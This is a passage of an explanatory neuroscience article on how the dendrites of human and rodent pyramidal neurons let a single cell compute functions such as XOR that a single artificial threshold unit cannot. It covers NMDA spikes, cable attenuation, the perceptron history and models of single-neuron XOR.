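# Single cortical neurons as deep neural networks: dendritic computation and the XOR problem in human pyramidal cells

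## A neuron and the artificial unit modelled on it

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out a brief electrical pulse when enough of those signals arrive close together. An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, consists of many small computing units, also called neurons because their inventors modelled them on the biological cell. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the products and applies one simple function to the sum. Neuroscientists have long doubted that a real neuron is that simple. One way to gauge how much more it does is to ask whether one biological neuron corresponds to one artificial unit or to a whole network of them.

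Two studies, from 2020 and 2021, suggest that a single neuron is more like a network of artificial units than like one unit. In the first, researchers recording from human brain tissue found that some electrical events in the branches of single neurons shrink as the input grows. In their computer model, one branch could use such events to compute exclusive-or (XOR, true when exactly one of two inputs is on), which a single artificial unit of the simplest kind cannot do. A year later, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one rat neuron, and needed five to eight layers of units. Most of the networks had about 1,000 units, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?*. In the same article, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay cautioned that the study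 compares one model with another.

### From synapse to spike

Both studies concern pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex (the folded sheet that covers the brain). The cell body, or soma, is roughly triangular. *Pyramidal Neurons Are Not Generalizable Building Blocks of Cortical Networks* describes basal dendrites (input branches) and a single axon (the output fibre) leaving the base of the triangle. One apical dendrite rises from the tip, gives off side branches and ends in a tuft in layer 1, at the surface of the cortex. Anatomists number the layers from the surface down, so layer 2/3 (L2/3) lies above layer 5 (L5).

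The dendrites of a human L2/3 cell have an average total length of 11.6 mm, compared with 5.5 mm in rodents, according to Tore, Monni and colleagues' review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (2026). Eyal, Verhoog and colleagues estimate in *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (2018) that such a cell has about 30,000 excitatory synapses. A synapse is the contact where another neuron's axon delivers its signal. In their models, the excitatory synapses sit on spines, which are tiny knobs on the dendrite.

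The inside of a neuron is electrically negative compared with the fluid around it, and this voltage difference is called the membrane potential. *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo* (Cornejo, Bouazza-Arostegui et al., 2026) reports a resting potential of about −66 mV in L2/3 cells of living, anaesthetized mice. Ions (charged atoms) cross the membrane through protein pores called ion channels. Some channels are always open and produce a steady leak, while others open when a chemical binds to them or when the voltage enters a certain range. Excitatory input depolarizes the cell, meaning that it moves the voltage up towards zero, and inhibitory input opposes this change.

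When a spike reaches the end of an axon, the axon releases a chemical. At excitatory synapses this is glutamate, and it opens channels in the dendrite on the other side. The current through them follows

I = g × (V − E)

where g is the conductance, which rises as more channels open, V is the local membrane potential, and E is the reversal potential, the voltage at which the current stops. For excitatory channels E is about 0 mV. At −66 mV, then, 66 mV drives the current. If neighbouring synapses have already brought the same spot up to −33 mV, an identical synapse delivers half as much. Even in a dendrite with no other machinery, the contribution of a synapse depends a little on what the others are doing.

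Glutamate acts on two kinds of channel that matter here. AMPA channels are quick: in Eyal and colleagues' models their conductance rises with a time constant of 0.3 ms and decays with one of 1.8 ms. NMDA channels are slower (8 and 35 ms in the same models), and they need depolarization as well as glutamate, because at rest magnesium ions block the pore. The usual formula for the unblocked fraction, with the values that Eyal and colleagues fitted to human cells and V in millivolts, is

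B(V) = 1 / (1 + 0.28 × e^(−0.077V))

which works out at about 2% at −66 mV, 14% at −40 mV and 43% at −20 mV. A lone synapse therefore acts almost entirely through AMPA channels. A group of synapses firing together on one stretch of dendrite can unblock NMDA channels, whose current depolarizes the stretch further and unblocks more of them. With this mechanism, and with voltage-gated sodium and calcium channels, a branch can produce a local spike of its own.

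Most inhibitory synapses in the cortex release GABA, which opens chloride channels. This usually lowers the membrane voltage, but it can also inhibit the neuron without changing the voltage. If the membrane is already at the reversal potential for chloride, no net current flows through the open channels, but they still let excitatory current from elsewhere leak out, an effect called shunting. Stingl, Draguhn and Both (2024) explain in *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* that the effect of shunting depends on where the synapse is. Inhibition near the soma weakens input from every dendrite, whereas inhibition on one branch can eliminate that branch's input and leave the next branch almost unaffected.

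The voltage change at a synapse then has to reach the soma, and most of it does not. A dendrite behaves like a badly insulated cable. Current flowing along it meets resistance from the fluid inside, and some leaks out through the membrane on the way. In a long uniform cable a steady voltage falls off as

V(x) = V₀ × e^(−x/λ)

where x is the distance travelled and λ, the length constant, is the distance over which the voltage drops to 37% of its starting value. Thicker dendrites have a longer λ. Brief signals fare worse than steady ones because the membrane also stores charge (its capacitance), which flattens a pulse and spreads it out in time.

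Synaptic signals lose most of their voltage on the way to the soma. In Eyal and colleagues' models of six human cells, one active synapse raised the voltage by 12.7 mV in the head of its spine, 9.7 mV at the spine's base and 0.3 mV at the soma. Cornejo and colleagues measured a similar loss in mice, using an electrode in the soma and a fluorescent protein in the dendrites whose brightness varies with voltage. Isolated inputs of about 23 mV in the spine and 15 mV in the adjacent dendrite produced an average of 0.6 mV at the soma, compared with the 2.7 mV predicted by the exponential formula. The exact ratio is somewhat uncertain because the dendritic values are estimated from brightness, but for most of these events the electrode recorded nothing distinguishable from noise.

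The inputs that reach the soma add up there. If the total lifts the voltage past a threshold at the start of the axon, voltage-gated sodium channels open in a chain reaction and a spike runs down the axon. The spike is all-or-none, so stronger input produces more spikes, or earlier ones, but hardly bigger ones. Eyal and colleagues' models needed about 134 synapses active at once for a 50% chance of a spike. At 0.3 mV each, 134 inputs would sum to about 40 mV. That is the right order of magnitude for the rise from rest to threshold, so addition is a reasonable first approximation.

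### The artificial unit

McCulloch and Pitts (1943) built a theory on that approximation in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*. They wanted to show that networks of neurons could carry out logic, so they needed a neuron simple enough to reason about. Their model neuron either fires or does not, and it fires when a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active within a very short window. A single active inhibitory synapse prevents it from firing. The only significant delay is at the synapse, and the wiring never changes.

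The McCulloch-Pitts neuron has no dendrites. Synapses run from the axon of one cell to the soma of another, and the number needed for firing is the same wherever they sit on the cell, although a few pages earlier McCulloch and Pitts write that a neuron fires when impulses arrive at enough "neighboring synapses". They knew they were simplifying. Several of their theorems prove that a more complex neuron can be replaced by a small net of simple ones. For example, a cell that sums inputs over time can be replaced by one that sums only simultaneous inputs, with chains of extra neurons in front of it to supply the delays. They added that neither of them took this formal equivalence for a factual explanation. Whether complexity lay inside one cell or among several made no difference to their theory of what nets can compute, but it does matter for working out how many artificial units are needed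 to match one real cell.

Like the McCulloch-Pitts neuron, the unit in Rosenblatt's *The Perceptron* (1958) has a threshold and no dendrites. It fires when the algebraic sum of its excitatory and inhibitory inputs reaches that threshold, so inhibition subtracts from excitation, whereas in McCulloch and Pitts's model any active inhibitory input prevented firing. Rosenblatt connected many of the units at random because he thought the exact wiring of earlier logical models biologically hopeless. The network learns by changing the "value" of each association unit, which measures how effective its outgoing impulses are and generally rises with activity. Rosenblatt (1962) called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model", though by no means a complete one.

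The unit in a modern network is a direct descendant:

y = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, either raw data such as the brightness of a pixel or the outputs of other units. Each w is a weight, which can be positive or negative and represents the strength of a synapse. The bias b shifts the sum up or down, and f is the activation function. If f gives 1 when the total is zero or more and 0 otherwise, the unit is a threshold unit, with a threshold of −b on the weighted sum. Modern networks mostly use smoother functions, or one that turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the network's errors.

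Units are arranged in layers. Those in the first layer receive the data, those in the next receive the first layer's outputs, and so on to the output layer. Any layer of units between the data and the output layer is a hidden layer, and depth is the number of layers a signal passes through. Adding layers expands the range of functions a network can compute only if f is nonlinear. If every unit just passed on its weighted sum, two consecutive layers would compute a weighted sum of weighted sums, which a single layer with suitable weights could also compute. With a nonlinear f, later layers can build on distinctions made by earlier ones, so the network can compute functions that a single unit cannot.

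The formula describes a point neuron, which treats the whole pyramidal cell as one location with one sum. The fading of signals along dendrites does not by itself refute this model. If a distant synapse always lost 95% of its effect on the way to the soma, a small weight would capture the loss perfectly. But no fixed set of weights can express interactions in which the effect of one input depends on which other inputs are active and where they are on the dendritic tree. Shunting and the NMDA channel both produce such interactions. Measurements are needed to determine how strong they are and whether a single unit or only a network could reproduce the outcome.

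### Recording from a slice

The measurements come largely from thin slices of brain kept alive in a dish. Human slices come from operations for epilepsy or a tumour, in which surgeons sometimes remove cortex to reach the diseased part. Eyal and colleagues put this tissue in ice-cold fluid within 30 seconds, started slicing within 15 minutes and cut it 350 to 400 micrometres thick. Such slices stay usable for more than 24 hours, according to *DuBois-Reymond prize lecture 2024* (Peng and Mittermaier, 2026).

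The standard instrument is the patch electrode, a fine glass pipette filled with a salt solution. *Whole-cell patch clamp and extracellular electrophysiology recordings in mouse brain slices* (Chen, Shi and Guo, 2025) describes the procedure for mouse tissue. The experimenter lowers the pipette under a microscope until its tip makes a small dimple in the membrane, then applies gentle suction. The membrane seals to the glass so tightly that the resistance rises above a billion ohms. A second, sharper suction breaks the patch of membrane under the tip, so that the pipette opens directly into the cell. An amplifier can then inject a known current and record the voltage.

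A patch electrode records the voltage only at its tip. In the soma, it records the cell's output but only a weakened trace of events in the dendrites. To observe a dendrite directly, the experimenter has to patch the dendrite itself, which is far thinner than the soma. *The Global Spike* measured how much voltage passes between the two sites by placing an electrode in each, injecting current through one, and comparing the voltages. In such experiments, "stronger input" usually means more injected current. Injected current is a controlled substitute for synaptic input, but it enters at one point and, unlike synaptic current, does not depend on the local voltage.

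Slicing also cuts off some axons and dendrites, and it removes most of the input a neuron would receive in a living brain. Human tissue adds another difficulty because every donor is a patient, often on medication. Peng and Mittermaier note that no healthy control tissue exists. Researchers instead look for effects of the disease by comparing epilepsy patients with tumour patients.

### Building a neuron in a computer

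No electrode array reaches every branch of a cell at once, so for the whole tree researchers turn to a compartmental model. They trace a stained neuron in three dimensions and divide it into short pieces, each small enough to have a single voltage. For every piece i the computer solves an equation, which Wybo, Ewert and colleagues (2026), in *A NEST-based framework unlocks massively parallel simulation of networks of multi-compartment neurons*, give in this general form:

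cᵢ dVᵢ/dt = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + g_L(E_L − Vᵢ) + I_channels + I_synapses

The left side is the compartment's capacitance times the rate at which its voltage changes. On the right, the first term is the current from the neighbouring compartments j, and the second is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest. The last two are the currents through voltage-gated channels and through synapses. The program advances all the equations together in steps of a small fraction of a millisecond. With only one compartment, the neighbour term disappears and the equation describes a point neuron. *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell* uses a widely used model of a rat L5 pyramidal cell for its simulations, with 108 compartments in the apical tree and 83 in the basal one.

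Modellers get the cell's shape from microscopy, but they mostly have to estimate the number of channels of each type in each piece by fitting the model to recordings. Eyal and colleagues adjusted 29 parameters per cell, starting from 1,000 random settings and keeping the best through 500 rounds of mutation and selection, until the simulated spikes resembled recorded ones. A good match does not guarantee the right parameters. In *Jaxley*, Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues (2025) tested an artificial case in which they knew the voltage in every branch of an L5 cell, far more than any experiment supplies. Even then, the data only weakly constrained some of the channel densities.

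A model is also limited by the recordings used to build it. Eyal and colleagues included voltage-gated channels in the soma and axon of their human cell models but not in the dendrites, because in 2018 they had no recordings from human dendrites to fit.

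## Why a single threshold unit cannot compute XOR, and what can

For a threshold unit with threshold θ and two inputs, each either 0 or 1, the rule is

y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ θ, and y = 0 otherwise

Each row of the XOR truth table puts a condition on the weights and the threshold:

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

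Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. The first row makes θ positive, so 2θ is greater than θ, and w₁ + w₂ must also exceed θ. But the last row requires w₁ + w₂ < θ, so no weights satisfy all four rows. Negative weights do not help, because the argument does not depend on the sign of w₁ or w₂.

The same proof can be shown geometrically. The four input patterns are the corners of a square, and the equation w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = θ defines a straight line. The unit outputs 1 on one side of the line and 0 on the other. For XOR, the two corners that need a 1 are diagonally opposite, as are the two that need a 0, and no straight line can separate one pair from the other. A function is linearly separable if a line (or, with more inputs, a plane or hyperplane) can divide its 1-cases from its 0-cases.

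A threshold unit can compute a smaller share of the possible truth tables as the number of inputs grows. With two inputs, it can compute 14 of 16, all except XOR and its opposite, "both or neither". With three it can compute 104 of 256, and with four only 1,882 of 65,536, or about 3%. The table in *Linear separability* gives 94,572 for five inputs, or roughly one in 45,000. Mathematicians have no exact formula that works for any number of inputs, according to *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (2026). These fractions are a poor guide to how often this limit would affect a real neuron, because most truth tables with five inputs are arbitrary lists of 0s and 1s.

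### What Minsky and Papert showed

XOR owes much of its fame to *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by the MIT researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. The machine they analysed adds a layer of detectors before a single threshold unit. Each detector receives some of the inputs, and the threshold unit weighs the detectors' outputs. Minsky and Papert asked how many inputs a single detector must receive for the machine to compute a given function. For XOR, the answer is two. XOR is the smallest case of parity, the function that determines whether an odd number of inputs is on. To compute parity over n inputs, at least one detector must receive all n. The lecture notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* contrast this result with the message many readers took away, that neural networks in general cannot compute XOR.

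Minsky and Papert's 1969 book, *Perceptrons*, did not prove that networks with hidden units share the limits of single-layer machines. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, credit Minsky and Papert with pointing out that a large enough layer of hidden units can support any mapping from inputs to outputs. But in 1969 there was no learning rule for hidden units as dependable as the one for single-layer machines, and Minsky and Papert were still pessimistic. In a 1971 report they guessed that one type of network with a hidden layer could do little more than a simple perceptron, but admitted that almost nothing was known about it. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, wrote that AI researchers had taken the book as proof that neural nets were universally bad, although more than half of it was about what perceptrons can do.

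The theorem is about a formula with one weighted sum and one threshold. Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* (2020) described XOR as a computation that theorists had classed as unsolvable by single-neuron systems. A point neuron follows the formula, so it cannot compute XOR. Whether a cell with dendrites can depends on what the dendrites do to the sum.

### Two ways to get XOR

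One remedy is to add a second unit. Let a hidden unit h detect the case where both inputs are on, and let the output unit subtract it:

h = 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2

y = 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2h ≥ 1

| x₁ | x₂ | h | x₁ + x₂ − 2h | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Rumelhart and colleagues draw this network with thresholds of 1.5 and 0.5, which give the same outputs because the sums are whole numbers. The output unit is still an ordinary threshold unit, but it now has three inputs. The third input moves the corner (1, 1) out of the plane of the square, where a flat surface can separate it from the two cases that should output 1. The main contribution of Rumelhart and colleagues was a procedure for finding such weights from examples. The procedure was not quick, and Papert cites an XOR network that needed 2,232 repetitions of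 a training cycle.

The other remedy keeps a single unit and changes its response. Suppose the unit adds its inputs with weights of 1 and outputs 1 only when the sum lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The sums for the four rows are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0. In the picture, the unit has two parallel boundary lines and outputs 1 in the strip between them. The response is non-monotonic, meaning it rises and then falls as the input grows.

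A strip does not solve everything. No unit of this kind can compute parity for three inputs, whatever its weights. Say the strip lies above zero. Each input alone must land in the strip, so all three weights are positive. All three together must land in it too. But then the sum for any two inputs lies between the sum for one and the sum for three, so it falls in the strip as well, where parity requires a 0. (If the strip lies below zero, the same argument works with the signs reversed.)

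### A function that is not separable but never falls

XOR combines two difficulties that are easy to confuse. It is not linearly separable, and it also requires the output to drop from 1 to 0 when an input is added. Another function has only the first difficulty:

(A and B) or (C and D)

To compute what neuroscientists call the feature binding function, a cell must respond to either of two complete objects but not to a mixture of their features. For example, suppose A and B are the orientation and position of one bar, and C and D are the orientation and position of another. The cell should respond to A with B or to C with D, but not to A with D.

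One threshold unit cannot do this. Let a, b, c and d be its weights and θ its threshold. The unit must fire for the two complete objects, so a + b ≥ θ and c + d ≥ θ, which add up to a + b + c + d ≥ 2θ. It must not fire for the mixtures, two of which require a + c < θ and b + d < θ, which add up to a + b + c + d < 2θ. These sums contradict each other, so no choice of weights and threshold works.

The proof works because the two sets of patterns use the same inputs in different pairings. It is an instance of a general theorem. According to *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (2018), a threshold unit can compute a function if and only if no collection of the function's 1-cases has the same sum as an equally large collection of its 0-cases, with repeats allowed. For XOR, the 1-cases (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the 0-cases (0, 0) and (1, 1) both sum to (1, 1). XOR and the feature binding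 function both fail this test, so separability alone does not distinguish them.

For a neuron with branches, however, the feature binding function is easy. Put A and B on one branch and C and D on another. Let each branch pass on 1 if both of its inputs are active and 0 otherwise, and let the soma fire if it receives at least 1:

branch 1 = 1 if A + B ≥ 2

branch 2 = 1 if C + D ≥ 2

y = 1 if branch 1 + branch 2 ≥ 1

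Dendritic subunits are regions of dendrite that each apply their own nonlinear function to their inputs before passing the result to the soma. A local spike, such as one that NMDA channels can sustain, would make a branch's function roughly a threshold.

A branch without spikes can also help, provided that it saturates. Let each branch pass on its sum up to a maximum of 1, so that a second active input on the same branch adds nothing, and let the soma require a total of 2. The cell then computes

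(A or B) and (C or D)

This function is not linearly separable either. Its 1-cases include A with C and B with D, its 0-cases include A with B and C with D, and the proof above runs again with the inequalities swapped. The two cells differ only when exactly two inputs are active, which is where an equally weighted sum is no use, since it is always 2:

| Active inputs | Plain sum | Thresholded branches | Saturating branches |
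|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 + 0, fires | 1 + 0, silent |
| C and D | 2 | 0 + 1, fires | 0 + 1, silent |
| One from each branch | 2 | 0 + 0, silent | 1 + 1, fires |

A neuron responds more strongly to clustered input if its branches have thresholds, and to scattered input if they saturate. *Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute Linearly Non-separable Functions* (Cazé, Humphries and Gutkin, 2013) gives hearing as an example of the saturating case. If inputs A and B come from the left ear and C and D from the right, the cell responds only when both ears supply input.

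### How little dendrite it takes

Earlier theoretical work had assumed many independent branches, each able to produce spikes. Cazé and colleagues set out to find how little of this was needed. Their model neuron adds some inputs directly at the soma, passes others through one nonlinear branch, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. All weights are zero or positive. They used a computer to search ranges of whole-number weights and thresholds and counted the different functions the model computed, treating functions that differed only in how the inputs were labelled as the same.

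One branch was enough to compute functions that are not linearly separable. A spiking branch added 3 functions for four inputs, 89 for five and more than 9,000 for six. A saturating branch added the same 3 for four inputs and up to about 9,000 for six, though fewer than the spiking branch over the same range of parameters. The search could have missed some functions, so the totals are lower bounds.

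For example, a cell with a threshold of 2 computes the feature binding function if A and B each contribute 1 at the soma and a spiking branch contributes 2 when C and D are both active and nothing otherwise. With a threshold of 3 and a branch that saturates without spiking, contributing 2 when C, D or both are active, the cell computes (A or B) and (C or D). A with B gives 2 and C with D gives 2, so neither pair alone makes the cell fire, but one input from each pair gives 3.

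With enough branches, Cazé and colleagues proved, either kind of neuron can compute every positive function, which means every function whose output never falls when an input is added. The two kinds get there differently. A spiking branch can detect one complete combination and fire the cell without help from the others. A saturating branch cannot do this, so the branches have to act together. To build the feature binding function from saturating branches, for example, rewrite it as

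(A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D)

and give each bracket its own branch. The cell fires when all four are active. A with B activates all four, whereas A with C leaves the last one silent. In such a cell a branch can be at its maximum while the soma does nothing, so an experimenter who found that branches and soma preferred different stimuli could not conclude that the dendrites were idle.

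Real dendrites saturate because active synapses reduce the voltage that drives current through neighbouring synapses, an effect that is strong on thin branches. Cazé and colleagues tested whether this saturation is enough to compute the function, using a compartmental model of a cerebellar stellate cell, a small inhibitory neuron with passive dendrites. Four groups of 100 simulated input cells contacted two of its dendrites, two groups on each. For the same number of incoming spikes, the model fired significantly more often when the two active groups were on different dendrites than when they shared one. The test covered ten trials per condition and showed a difference in the probability of firing, so Cazé and colleagues call the result an approximation to the function.

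*All neurons can perform linearly non-separable computations* (Cazé, 2022) extends the argument to cells too compact to have separate branches, such as cerebellar granule cells. The model has a single voltage, which acts on every synapse equally and so cannot make one group of synapses saturate independently of another. Cazé instead assumed that the excitatory conductance has an upper limit on each patch of membrane. Two active inputs on the same patch reach that patch's limit, while two on different patches can produce twice as much conductance. The model responded differently to clustered and scattered inputs, and an ordinary model with unlimited conductance did not.

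The claim about all neurons therefore depends on the assumed limit. Cazé proposes a direct test, stimulating four groups of the fibres that supply granule cells in the relevant combinations to see which cells respond, but the paper contains only simulations. The two studies do show that a neuron can compute a non-separable function without dendritic spikes and with very little dendrite.

### Why excitation and monotonic branches cannot give XOR

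The same mathematics shows where this ability stops. Write the neuron with branches as

y = 1 if f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + … + fₘ(sₘ) ≥ θ

where sₖ is the weighted sum of the inputs on branch k and fₖ is that branch's response. Suppose that every weight is zero or positive, as it is when all the synapses are excitatory, and that every fₖ is monotonic, so that it never falls as sₖ grows. Now switch on one more input. Each sₖ stays the same or rises. So does each fₖ(sₖ), and so does the total. If the neuron was firing before, it is still firing.

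Excitatory synapses on thresholded branches cannot compute XOR. When x₁ is on and x₂ is off, the output must be 1, and switching x₂ on must lower it to 0. Switching on an excitatory input can never lower the output, even with more branches, sharper thresholds or further layers of branches feeding into branches. Cazé and colleagues prove this in their first lemma. Together with their proof about positive functions, it shows that excitatory synapses on thresholded branches can compute all the functions whose output never falls when an input is switched on, and no others.

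The literature does not always distinguish between the two difficulties. The abstract of the 2013 paper names XOR as an example of what spiking branches let a pyramidal neuron compute, but the paper's lemma rules this out if all the synapses are excitatory. Cazé is more careful in 2022, noting that his four-input function, unlike XOR, needs only excitation and a monotonic response.

What a neuron needs to compute XOR also depends on how its inputs are coded. Suppose each input comes with a partner fibre that is active when the input is off. Then XOR becomes (x₁ and not-x₂) or (x₂ and not-x₁), where excitatory fibres carry the "not" signals. This is the feature binding function, which two thresholded branches can compute, but only because another cell has already inverted the inputs. If the only signals are x₁ and x₂, the neuron needs either inhibition or a response that falls when its input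 becomes too strong.

### Single-neuron XOR before 2020

The earlier idea relied on inhibition. In *Nonlinear Interactions in a Dendritic Tree*, Koch, Poggio and Torre (1983) simulated a type of ganglion cell from the cat's retina with passive dendrites and showed that an inhibitory synapse can veto an excitatory one by shunting, an analog version of "A and not B". The veto was strong and specific only when the inhibitory conductance peaked at about 50 nanosiemens or more, the inhibitory synapse lay on the path between the excitatory synapse and the soma, and the two signals overlapped substantially in time. Koch and colleagues suggested that such vetoes might explain how some ganglion cells respond to movement in one direction only. *Resonant hierarchies* reports that intracellular recordings from visual cortex later confirmed that visual input evokes strong, brief shunting inhibition.

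"A and not B" is not XOR, and a single threshold unit can already compute it with weights of 1 and −1 and a threshold of 1. XOR needs two such vetoes side by side:

branch 1 = 1 if x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1

branch 2 = 1 if x₂ − x₁ ≥ 1

y = 1 if branch 1 + branch 2 ≥ 1

The location requirement in the 1983 simulations would make this possible in a real dendrite, because each veto has to stay on its own branch. If both inhibitory signals acted on the whole cell, the model would again be one sum with fixed weights. Each input must also excite one branch and inhibit the other. An excitatory axon would have to recruit an inhibitory cell to do the inhibiting, so a small circuit would be computing XOR, with the neuron as one part of it. The hidden unit in the two-unit solution could be such an inhibitory cell, with its weight of −2 as the inhibitory synapse.

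Fromherz and Gaede (1993), in *Exclusive-OR function of single arborized neuron*, designed four branching model neurons that compute XOR from two excitatory inputs, without inhibitory synapses. Each neuron combines passive stretches with stretches that conduct full spikes. In two of the designs, one input alone sends a spike to the output, but when both inputs are active, their spikes meet head-on and vanish because each leaves the membrane behind it briefly unable to fire. A third design uses this recovery period directly, and the fourth uses an inversion of the voltage.

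The monotonicity argument does not apply to these neurons because it assumes that each branch computes a fixed function of a sum, whereas here the result depends on when and where the spikes arrive. This dependence is also a weakness, since Fromherz and Gaede report that XOR in every design depended critically on the timing of the inputs and on the delays in different branches. The four neurons show that the physics of excitable membrane permits XOR with excitation alone, but they do not show that any cell is built this way.

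At about the same time, Zador, Claiborne and Brown, in *Nonlinear Pattern Separation in Single Hippocampal Neurons with Active Dendritic Membrane*, found a mechanism that works much more like the unit with a strip. They modeled a real pyramidal neuron from the hippocampus (a region involved in memory), dividing its traced shape into 3,000 compartments. They made the dendrites passive except at one branch point, where they placed a "cold spot", a patch of calcium channels together with a dense patch of potassium channels that open when calcium builds up inside the cell.

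Moderate input depolarizes the soma past its spike threshold of about −55 mV, so the cell fires, but most of the calcium channels at the cold spot stay closed. Stronger input brings the cold spot close to −28 mV, the voltage at which half of those channels open. Calcium enters, the potassium channels open in response, and the outward potassium current holds the soma below threshold. In sample runs, the cell fired only when about 20 to 60 synapses were active. Without the cold spot, more input always made a spike more likely.

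The neuron can compute XOR if two groups of synapses feed the same cold spot. With 40 synapses in each group, either group alone falls inside the window, but both together, at 80, fall outside it. The simulations included random background activity, so the outcome varied from run to run. Zador and colleagues therefore call the result an "analog stochastic XOR", in which firing is likely with one group active and unlikely with neither or both. They contrast their model with that of Koch and colleagues, and with a 1987 model by Shepherd and Brayton in which excitable spines could compute AND and OR on their own but needed inhibitory synapses for other logical operations. In the cold-spot model, the neuron's own membrane provides the inhibition.

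Changing the channel parameters within the range of experimental uncertainty did not eliminate the firing window. The window also remained in the somatic voltage when Zador and colleagues removed the spike-generating channels from the soma, which confirmed that the cold spot was producing it. There was evidence for both types of channel in dendrites but no direct evidence that they sit together, as a cold spot requires. Zador and colleagues identified this co-location as the model's main untested assumption. Cazé describes the response later recorded in human pyramidal neurons as a similar kind of non-monotonic nonlinearity.

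## How dendritic branches act as separate nonlinear units

A formula can give each branch its own sum and function, but the branches of a real neuron are part of one continuous membrane and all lead to the same soma. A branch counts as a separate unit only if its inputs affect each other far more than they affect inputs elsewhere, and if it responds nonlinearly to their combined strength.

### Why distance separates inputs

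A steady current changes the local voltage by the current times the input resistance, which measures how hard it is for charge to leave that spot. A thin branch has a high input resistance because it has little membrane for charge to leak through and its narrow core resists flow towards the soma. A small synaptic current therefore causes a large local depolarization. The same current barely changes the voltage at the soma, which has far more membrane and several thick dendrites attached.

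Larkum, Waters and colleagues (2007), in *Dendritic Spikes in Apical Dendrites of Neocortical Layer 2/3 Pyramidal Neurons*, measured these properties by patching the soma and apical dendrite of the same rat cell. Input resistance rose by 37% of its somatic value for every 100 µm along the dendrite. A steady voltage fell to 37% of its starting value over 302 µm towards the soma and 556 µm away from it. Brief synaptic potentials faded faster, falling to 37% over 122 µm towards the soma and 283 µm away from it. Signals fade faster towards the soma because its large size and low resistance draw off their charge, whereas signals heading outwards enter thinner branches with closed ends.

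A signal from one branch to another must therefore first travel toward the soma, the direction in which it loses the most voltage. In the models by Eyal and colleagues, an active synapse depolarizes its immediate neighbour by nearly 9.7 mV, but a synapse on a separate branch by about 0.3 mV at most. Starting from −66 mV, the larger change doubles the fraction of NMDA channels free of magnesium, from 2.2% to 4.5%, while the smaller one leaves it at 2.2%.

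### How sodium and NMDA spikes start and end

Dendrites contain voltage-gated sodium channels like those in the axon, though at lower density. If enough nearby synapses are active together, they depolarize the membrane until some of these channels open. Sodium flows in, depolarizes the membrane further and opens more channels, producing a spike that can travel as channels in the next stretch of dendrite open too. Within a few milliseconds the sodium channels inactivate, potassium channels open and the voltage drops. Because the spike is so brief, it may reach the soma as only a small bump, or spikelet. The same sodium channels help an output spike spread backwards from the axon into the dendrites, which is called a backpropagating action potential.

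An NMDA spike depends on the magnesium block described earlier. Rearranging that formula gives

blocked channels / unblocked channels = 0.28 × e^(−0.077V)

The constant 0.28 reflects the magnesium concentration outside the cell. The exponential describes how depolarization helps to expel magnesium from the pore. The ratio is about 45 to 1 at −66 mV and halves with every 9 mV of depolarization. Multiplying the unblocked fraction by the driving voltage gives the relative current:

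| Membrane potential | Unblocked fraction | Driving voltage | Relative current |
|---|---|---|---|
| −66 mV | 2.2% | 66 mV | 1.4 |
| −50 mV | 7.1% | 50 mV | 3.5 |
| −40 mV | 14% | 40 mV | 5.6 |
| −20 mV | 43% | 20 mV | 8.7 |
| −10 mV | 62% | 10 mV | 6.2 |

As the branch depolarizes from rest to about −22 mV, NMDA channels unblock faster than the driving voltage shrinks, so their current grows sixfold, while the current through AMPA channels falls to a third. The leak current opposes the depolarization and grows in proportion to it. With few active synapses, the leak balances the synaptic current at a voltage only slightly above rest. With enough active synapses, the NMDA current exceeds the leak and the branch jumps to a much higher voltage, where it stays for tens of milliseconds until glutamate comes off the receptors.

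NMDA channels also need glutamate to open, so membrane without active synapses cannot regenerate the spike. The spike stays where the input is, and only a passive voltage spreads beyond it, fading as it goes.

Experimenters can separate dendritic sodium spikes from NMDA spikes. *Variable Dendritic Integration in Hippocampal CA3 Pyramidal Neurons* used a laser to release glutamate at chosen spines, and found that sodium spikes usually took 5 to 20 synapses, compared with 20 to 40 for NMDA spikes. *NMDA spikes mediate amplification of inputs in the rat piriform cortex* used tetrodotoxin, which blocks sodium channels. It removed the fast spikelet that sometimes came before the slow NMDA spike, but the NMDA spike kept about 91% of its height, which was not significantly different from control.

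Schiller, Major and colleagues (2000), in *NMDA spikes in basal dendrites of cortical pyramidal neurons*, triggered NMDA spikes by activating clustered inputs on basal dendrites. At the soma, the spikes peaked at 5.9 mV on average, lasted 64 ms at half their height, and amplified the response by 226%. Calcium rose only in the activated segment, as expected of a spike that cannot travel. A 5.9 mV depolarization is far too small to bring a resting cell to its firing threshold, so the cell needs other inputs to fire.

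### Two inputs on one branch or on two

A local spike alone does not rule out the point neuron model, which allows a single nonlinear function of the total input. If that function is steep, two inputs together could also produce a response larger than the sum of their separate responses. However, the model predicts that the inputs' locations make no difference once the size of each input's effect at the soma is known.

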